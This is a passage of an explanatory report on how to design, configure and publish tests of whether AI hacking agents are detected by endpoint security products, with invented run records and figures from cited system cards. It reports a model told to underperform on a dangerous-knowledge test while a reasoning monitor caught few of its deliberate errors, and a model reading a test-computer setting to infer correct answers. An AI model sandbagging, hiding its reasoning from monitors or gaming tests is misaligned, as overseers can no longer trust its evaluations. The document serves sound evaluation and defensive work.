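This invented defence reproduces both of Picus's figures while treating scripted and autonomous attackers alike. Autonomy and the task may both contribute to the real difference, but the published percentages don't show how much comes from each. To find out, Picus, or preferably an independent team, would have to run scripted and autonomous attacks with the same starting point and goal against the same defences.

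### Three ways to design the test

Testers can choose between a fixed replay, a free agent, and a free agent with fixed milestones:

| Design | What stays the same | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replay | Every action and its order | Which known actions a product detects | The attacker can't react |
| Free agent | The goal, network and defence | Whether an agent reaches the goal, and by what route | Runs are hard to compare |
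| Free agent with fixed milestones | The same, plus points at which testers compare runs | How far agents get before detection | Milestones may not fit every route |

A fixed replay, which is MITRE's design, is the best choice for comparing products and for checking that an EDR product works before anyone relies on it to measure an agent. Testers could also take the script from an AI agent instead of a human group, by recording the agent's run and repeating its actions against several products. This would show how each product handles that agent's behaviour. But if a product blocked an action, the later actions that depended on it would no longer make sense, and the recording would represent only one of the many routes the agent might have taken.

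An agent that chooses its own steps is closest to a real intruder and can find routes that the testers never thought of, as one did on AISI's research platform. This design works well for testing only whether an agent can reach a certain goal on a certain network. It is a poor way to compare stealth, because an agent may be quiet only because it stopped early.

Fixed milestones make such comparisons possible while leaving the agent free to choose its actions. Each milestone has to describe a result, such as "controls a web server", rather than a method. On the small network with two web servers, testers using the milestone "controls the first web server" would have missed the attacker that went through the second. If testers have planted no route, as in AISI's hardened range, they have no intended steps to list and must define every milestone by its result.

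Testers can then count how many runs reach each milestone and how many do so before the first alert. Suppose two agents each attack a network 20 times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs that reach the database | 12 | 6 |
| Runs that reach it before the first alert | 2 | 5 |
| Unnoticed successes as a share of all runs | 10% | 25% |
| Unnoticed successes as a share of successful runs | 17% | 83% |

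Agent A reaches the database twice as often as Agent B, but Agent B is more dangerous to a company that responds quickly to alerts. It is safer to compare the agents by the share of all runs that reach the database quietly than by the share of successful runs that were quiet. When blocking is on, the product stops many of the noisier runs before they reach the database, so most successful runs are quiet, and a percentage based only on those runs would make the agent look stealthier than it is.

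The first alert is also a strict criterion, since a company may ignore it or take hours to respond. Testers could count the runs in which the agent reaches the database within, say, 30 minutes of the first alert. That would separate agents that a fast team could have stopped from those that finished before anyone could act.

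## How to configure the defence and report detection in AI intrusion tests

When an EDR product is used to measure whether an agent is detected, its settings can change the result even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 10 of 20 runs against a product that raises alerts but doesn't block. If an engineer has written detection rules for this agent's habits, the product may raise an alert before the agent reaches its goal in all 10, so the agent succeeds undetected in 0% of runs. If the network has only basic monitoring, there may be no alert in any of the 10, and the agent succeeds undetected in 50% of runs.

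### Who gains from which result

In a product test, a vendor wants high detection, but its competitors have reason to expose any exaggeration. In an AI intrusion test with a single product, the vendor wants high detection and the AI developer may want it too, because a model that sets off alarms looks less dangerous. Neither has much reason to complain if the defence is too well prepared for the agent.

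A test result that kept a model below a threshold for stricter safeguards would save its developer money and time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company classed the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first to reach that level. It then encrypted the model's saved versions, restricted internal use and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. It also monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

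The incentive does not determine the outcome, since OpenAI did put Astra in the burdensome category. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" also concerns what a model can break into and does not mention detection. Developers may profit from an alarming result, because some customers want a model with strong security skills. Companies that sell defences have a similar interest in alarming results, and a weakly configured product would help produce them.

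The model could also distort the measurement by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These results don't show that Astra would do this unprompted. But when an agent triggers an alarm, testers can't be certain that it was unable to avoid doing so.

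### Why a commercial product is an unsteady instrument

Fixing the settings is harder than it sounds. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attack tool 20 times over nine days against eight computers protected by Microsoft's Defender XDR, which includes an EDR product. They wanted to compare AI agents that choose a product's settings, but their main findings concern Defender itself. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool.

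The first problem was timing, because for one family of blocking rules Microsoft's log reports each process only once an hour, with the time of its first occurrence. For two of these rules, one against password theft and one against running programs remotely, the log never showed a block within a minute of a matching attack. The median gaps were between eight and 24 minutes. A tester who matched attacks and blocks by the minute would conclude, without enough evidence, that the rules had caught nothing.

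Counting the blocks would have been misleading too. The password rule fired 55 times during a campaign with 370 attempts to steal passwords, which makes it look as if the rule blocked 15% of them. Prinos and Brush checked which programs had set it off and found mostly ordinary Windows activity. Their two breakdowns of these programs differ, so the exact share of ordinary activity is uncertain, but the largest group in both is a standard Windows process.

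Defender can also cut off a user account without an administrator's rule when it detects signs of an attack. According to counts published by Prinos and Brush, the rules chosen by the AI agents produced 51 of 4,758 blocks, or about 1%, and this automatic response produced the rest. Almost all of the automatic blocks applied to the account that the attack tool started from. A different starting account might have led to a different result with identical settings.

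The number of automatic blocks also rose, from 111 in a test on 18 May to 991 two days later with the same settings. Prinos and Brush attribute this to changes in the product's behaviour, and new kinds of block did appear in the log. Alerts left over from previous runs are another possible cause. In early trials, they had raised the computers' risk ratings until the product shut down new attacks almost at once. The researchers introduced a full clean-up only after the second of their four pairs of trials, and the two later baseline tests had just two and 71 of the blocks they tracked. The attack tool also varied its route between runs, which may also have contributed to the ninefold increase.

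### A procedure for configuring the defence

The following procedure is inferred from these findings and the problems with MITRE's tests. Prinos and Brush recommend parts of it, including an attacker-side check on the product's logs and separate figures for automatic and chosen blocks.

1. A team that knows nothing about the planned attack or the agent's earlier runs configures the product for the test network, using only harmless activity.
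2. The testers publish the settings, or a sealed record of them, before the first run. They also fix the number of runs, the milestones and the main measure.
3. They run the network without an attacker and count the alerts and blocks.
4. They replay a known attack script to check that the product works.
5. They run the agent, resetting the computers, accounts, alerts and risk ratings each time.
6. They replay the script again to see whether the product has changed.
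7. Only then does the defence team see what it missed. It may change settings, log each change with a reason, and face new runs.

In the first step, the team needs time and must not know the attack. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises customers to let a new rule record activity for 30 days before it blocks anything, so they can see which legitimate programs it would stop. A product with every rule set to block on the first day would be stricter than one a careful customer had tuned, while one left on its default settings may be weaker. Testing both extremes would give readers a range, which is more useful than one figure when companies differ so much.

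Even when testers publish a product's settings, the vendor can still change the parts it controls from its own servers. Prinos and Brush turned off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft could change it during the experiment. This made the defence more stable but less like one with that protection on. Testers could instead leave it on and use the repeated script to detect changes. If the product raises alerts for 30 of the script's 60 actions at the start of the experiment and 45 at the end, it has become more sensitive, and agents tested on different days are no longer comparable. Testers can reduce the effect of such changes on the comparison by alternating the agents instead of finishing all runs of one before starting the next.

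When MITRE retests a product, its red team repeats the action that the product missed, but an AI agent might not. Testers therefore need a whole new set of runs after changing the defence, and these measure how well the altered defence performs against that agent in general.

Suppose the agent reaches its goal unnoticed in three of 20 runs. After the defence team adds two rules, it does so in one of 20, but alerts in an eight-hour run without an attacker rise from four to 19. The report should give the increase in false alarms alongside the improvement. The improvement may also be due to chance. If the rules made no difference, the four unnoticed successes would still split three to one or more unevenly between the two sets of runs about 60% of the time.

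OpenAI reported one before-and-after comparison of this kind, though for a browser instead of a network. The model, Astra, broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

### A record of one run

To make a table like MITRE's for an AI agent, testers first have to record what the agent did. In the invented example below, an agent starts on an employee's computer, and its goal is to read the company's customer records. Blocking is on, and the testers have set three milestones: control of an administrator's account, control of a second computer, and access to the records.

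| Action | Time | Behaviour | Technique | Agent's next move |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | Lists the accounts on the computer | Account discovery | Picks an administrator's account |
| 2 | 0:06 | Finds that account's password in a shared file | Unsecured credentials | Tries it elsewhere |
| 3 | 0:10 | Logs in to a file server | Remote services | Looks for more passwords |
| 4 | 0:21 | Tries to read passwords from the server's memory | OS credential dumping | Searches stored files instead |
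| 5 | 0:34 | Finds the database password in a settings file | Unsecured credentials | Logs in to the database |
| 6 | 0:41 | Reads the customer records | Data from information repositories | Stops, having reached the goal |

The second half of the record covers the product:

| Action | Telemetry | Alert category | Delay | Blocked |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None | – | No |
| 2 | No | None | – | No |
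| 3 | Yes | General | 14 minutes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Technique | Under 1 minute | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | None | – | No |
| 6 | Yes | Tactic | 9 minutes | No |

The record of the attack and the record of the defence's response should come from separate sources. Prinos and Brush found 15 cases in which the attack tool's log indicated that something had stopped a program from running. Defender's log had a matching block for 13 of them. Two unmatched cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a tester with only Defender's log would not have known about them.

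Testers should determine the agent's next move from its recorded actions, not from its explanations. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated attacks. Explanations can help testers interpret an action when they exist, but testers should not rely on them alone if the model can conceal its reasoning.

In this run, the first alert appeared on the console at 0:21, when the agent had reached two of the three milestones. It got to the records 20 minutes later. The block delayed it by 13 minutes before it found a password another way. The product recorded five of the six actions and raised three alerts, the last after the agent had read the records.

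This calculation needs the delay column because the alert about the file server describes an event at 0:10 but arrived at 0:24, so nobody watching the console could have reacted to it at 0:10. If testers used the time of the event, the first alert would seem to have come before the agent controlled a second computer, and the agent's measured progress would fall from two milestones to one.

### From one run to a result

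One run says little about an agent that behaves differently each time. Suppose the testers complete 20 runs with the same settings and count the milestones the agent had reached when the first alert arrived, or when the run ended if there was none:

| Milestones before the first alert | Runs |
|---|---:|
| None | 5 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 6 |
| All three | 3 |

The agent reached 27 milestones in 20 runs, an average of 1.35 out of three per run. It reached the customer records in nine runs, including three in which it got there before any alert. If the product raised 46 alerts about the agent's actions, the average is 2.3 alerts per run.

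Small changes in how a measure is worded produce different results from the same data. Suppose one of the three quiet successes did trigger an alert, but nine minutes after the agent had read the records. The agent then succeeded before any alert in three of 20 runs (15%), but succeeded with no alert at all in only two (10%). If two other runs failed early without triggering an alert, four of the 20 runs (20%) had no alert. All three percentages are correct, so testers who choose a measure after the runs can pick whichever result they prefer.

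False alarms can spoil these figures as well. If a product raises *λ* false alerts per hour at random, the chance of at least one during a run of *t* hours is:

1 − e^(−*λt*)

The run without an attacker produced four alerts in eight hours, so *λ* is 0.5 per hour. A 41-minute run therefore has about a 29% chance of containing at least one false alert. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, took 15.4 hours. At the same rate, more than 99.9% of runs that long would contain at least one false alert, so an agent that triggered no alerts itself would almost never be recorded as undetected.

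Testers have to link each alert to one of the agent's actions, for example by matching the computer, account and program involved, and separately report any alerts they cannot link. They also need to include harmless activity during the agent's runs, because otherwise a product that flags everything will look perfect.

### What developers and institutes disclose now

The GPT-6 Astra system card contains one figure that looks like a measure of stealth, a 52% average success rate in "evasion" from tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%, so Astra was hardly better at evasion. In another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved only 34.

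The 52% comes from separate, narrowly defined tasks. Irregular does not say which defences the model had to evade, how they were set up, or how many alerts it caused. The number therefore does not measure the chance that Astra would get through a company's network unnoticed. Readers also cannot combine it with the model's 100% in simulated network attacks, because those were different tasks.

Much of what OpenAI writes about evading monitors covers tests of whether its own systems can spot bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning and actions. This differs from detection by the victim of an intrusion, who sees only what the agent does on the victim's computers.

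AISI disclosed more about the defence in its Zero Energy test, at least about its gaps. The range ran automated endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router also let the models reach internal services from a better starting position than AISI had intended. These disclosures let readers see that the result may overstate what the models would achieve elsewhere.

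GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run, at median costs of $168 and $429 respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. These success and cost figures don't show whether or when the endpoint protection raised an alert.

| Part of the record | Irregular's test of Astra | AISI's Zero Energy, in press accounts | AISI's test on its own platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rates for each set of tasks | Every completed run for two models | One model found a five-step route |
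| Defence | Not described for evasion | Main features and gaps | Two monitoring systems, in general terms |
| Alerts | One evasion percentage | None given | One system flagged nothing, the other some behaviour |
| Delay, blocks and next moves | None given | None given | None given |

None of these tests was designed to measure an EDR product's response step by step, so the gaps don't prove that anyone is hiding bad results. Still, a company can't tell from public information whether it would notice such an agent. The defended ranges that AISI has announced could produce the missing data.

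### What can be public and what cannot

OpenAI and Irregular both withhold technical details because the flaws their tests uncovered may still exist in working systems. That is a good reason to hide how an agent broke in, but a much weaker reason to hide how many alerts it caused or how late they came. Knowing that an alert came 14 minutes late, for example, would do little to help an intruder.

The detailed record is more sensitive because, if it named the techniques a particular product missed, attackers could use it to choose their methods. MITRE publishes such gaps for named products, but it takes its attacks largely from public reports, whereas an AI agent may invent an attack that no defender has seen. Delaying publication would give the vendor time to fix the gap.

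Publishing the details of a test can also spoil later tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public collection of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the model may have seen such flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. A published cyber range has the same weakness, since a future model might have learned the location of its passwords in training. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used undisclosed scenarios for their more realistic tests. Keeping a test secret from the public is not quite enough, because the test computer can also reveal information. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some versions of the model used the name of a setting on that computer to work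 out how many answers were correct.

One possible division, again an inference from these cases, is:

| Part of the record | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times, alert categories, delays, blocks and milestones | Everyone | Readers need them to recalculate the result |
| Techniques | Everyone, after a delay | They may reveal a product's current gaps |
| Exact behaviour and next moves | Inspectors | They may describe a new attack |
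| Network plan, planted files and raw logs | Inspectors | They could end up in training data |

Outsiders can still check some details that testers keep private. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks which safeguards support transparency when testers can't release everything, and mentions hashes of non-public plans. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If testers publish the plan's hash before the first run, an inspector can later confirm that nobody altered the settings or the main measure. Testers should add random text to the file before hashing it, or someone could guess the contents by computing hashes for likely settings.

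The same proposal includes canaries, which are unique strings of text placed in test materials. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and testers can check whether a model reproduces it. A canary doesn't help if someone copies the material without the string.

Neither method prevents a developer from commissioning five tests and publishing the best. *Evaluation Cards* calls this a "file-drawer" risk and asks whether earlier versions of a model went through tests that nobody reported. A public register of planned tests would expose missing results if testers entered each test before it began.

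Someone also has to inspect the unpublished part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, lets developers rely on third-party statements when publication would be against the public interest. For intrusion tests, the inspector could be a government institute or an auditor with no stake in the product or the model. It would need the raw logs from both sides, because the tester's summary would repeat any mistake made in matching alerts to actions. The product's vendor could check the part about its own software, but only after the runs with frozen settings had ended.

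### One main figure and how to quote it

The best candidate for a main measure is the share of all runs in which the agent reached its goal before the product alerted on any of its actions. This measure avoids the distortions of a simple alert rate. In the invented test, it is three of 20 runs, or 15%.

Testers should set a minimum severity before the runs so that minor alerts no analyst would open do not count as warnings. The measure is also of little use for weak agents that never reach the goal. The number of milestones these agents reach before the first alert is more informative.

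The figure needs rules for anyone who quotes it, or it will go the way of the 100% claims in MITRE's rounds. These are a proposal:

- Give the count and base it on every run that began. A phrase such as "every completed run" leaves readers wondering how many runs did not finish, and why.
- Put the result with frozen settings first, and any result after changes second.
- Name the product, its settings and the date, and state whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone responded to alerts.
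- Add the overall success rate and the number of alerts in the run without an attacker.
- Make no claim about defences that were not in the test.

A statement that follows these recommendations might read: "With its safeguards off, the agent read the customer records in 9 of 20 runs, and in 3 of those it did so before any alert. The detection product ran on its default settings, and nobody responded to alerts. With no attacker present, the product raised four alerts in eight hours." The statement should also give the 95% confidence interval for the 3 of 20 result, because it is wide (3% to 38%). Even a result of 0 of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, so it would not justify a developer's claim that defenders always catch its model.

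Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a good example of the last rule when he commented on the Zero Energy result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that it provided no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences.

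Testers could make these rules a condition of access to the full results, but without MITRE's ban on comments about other participants.
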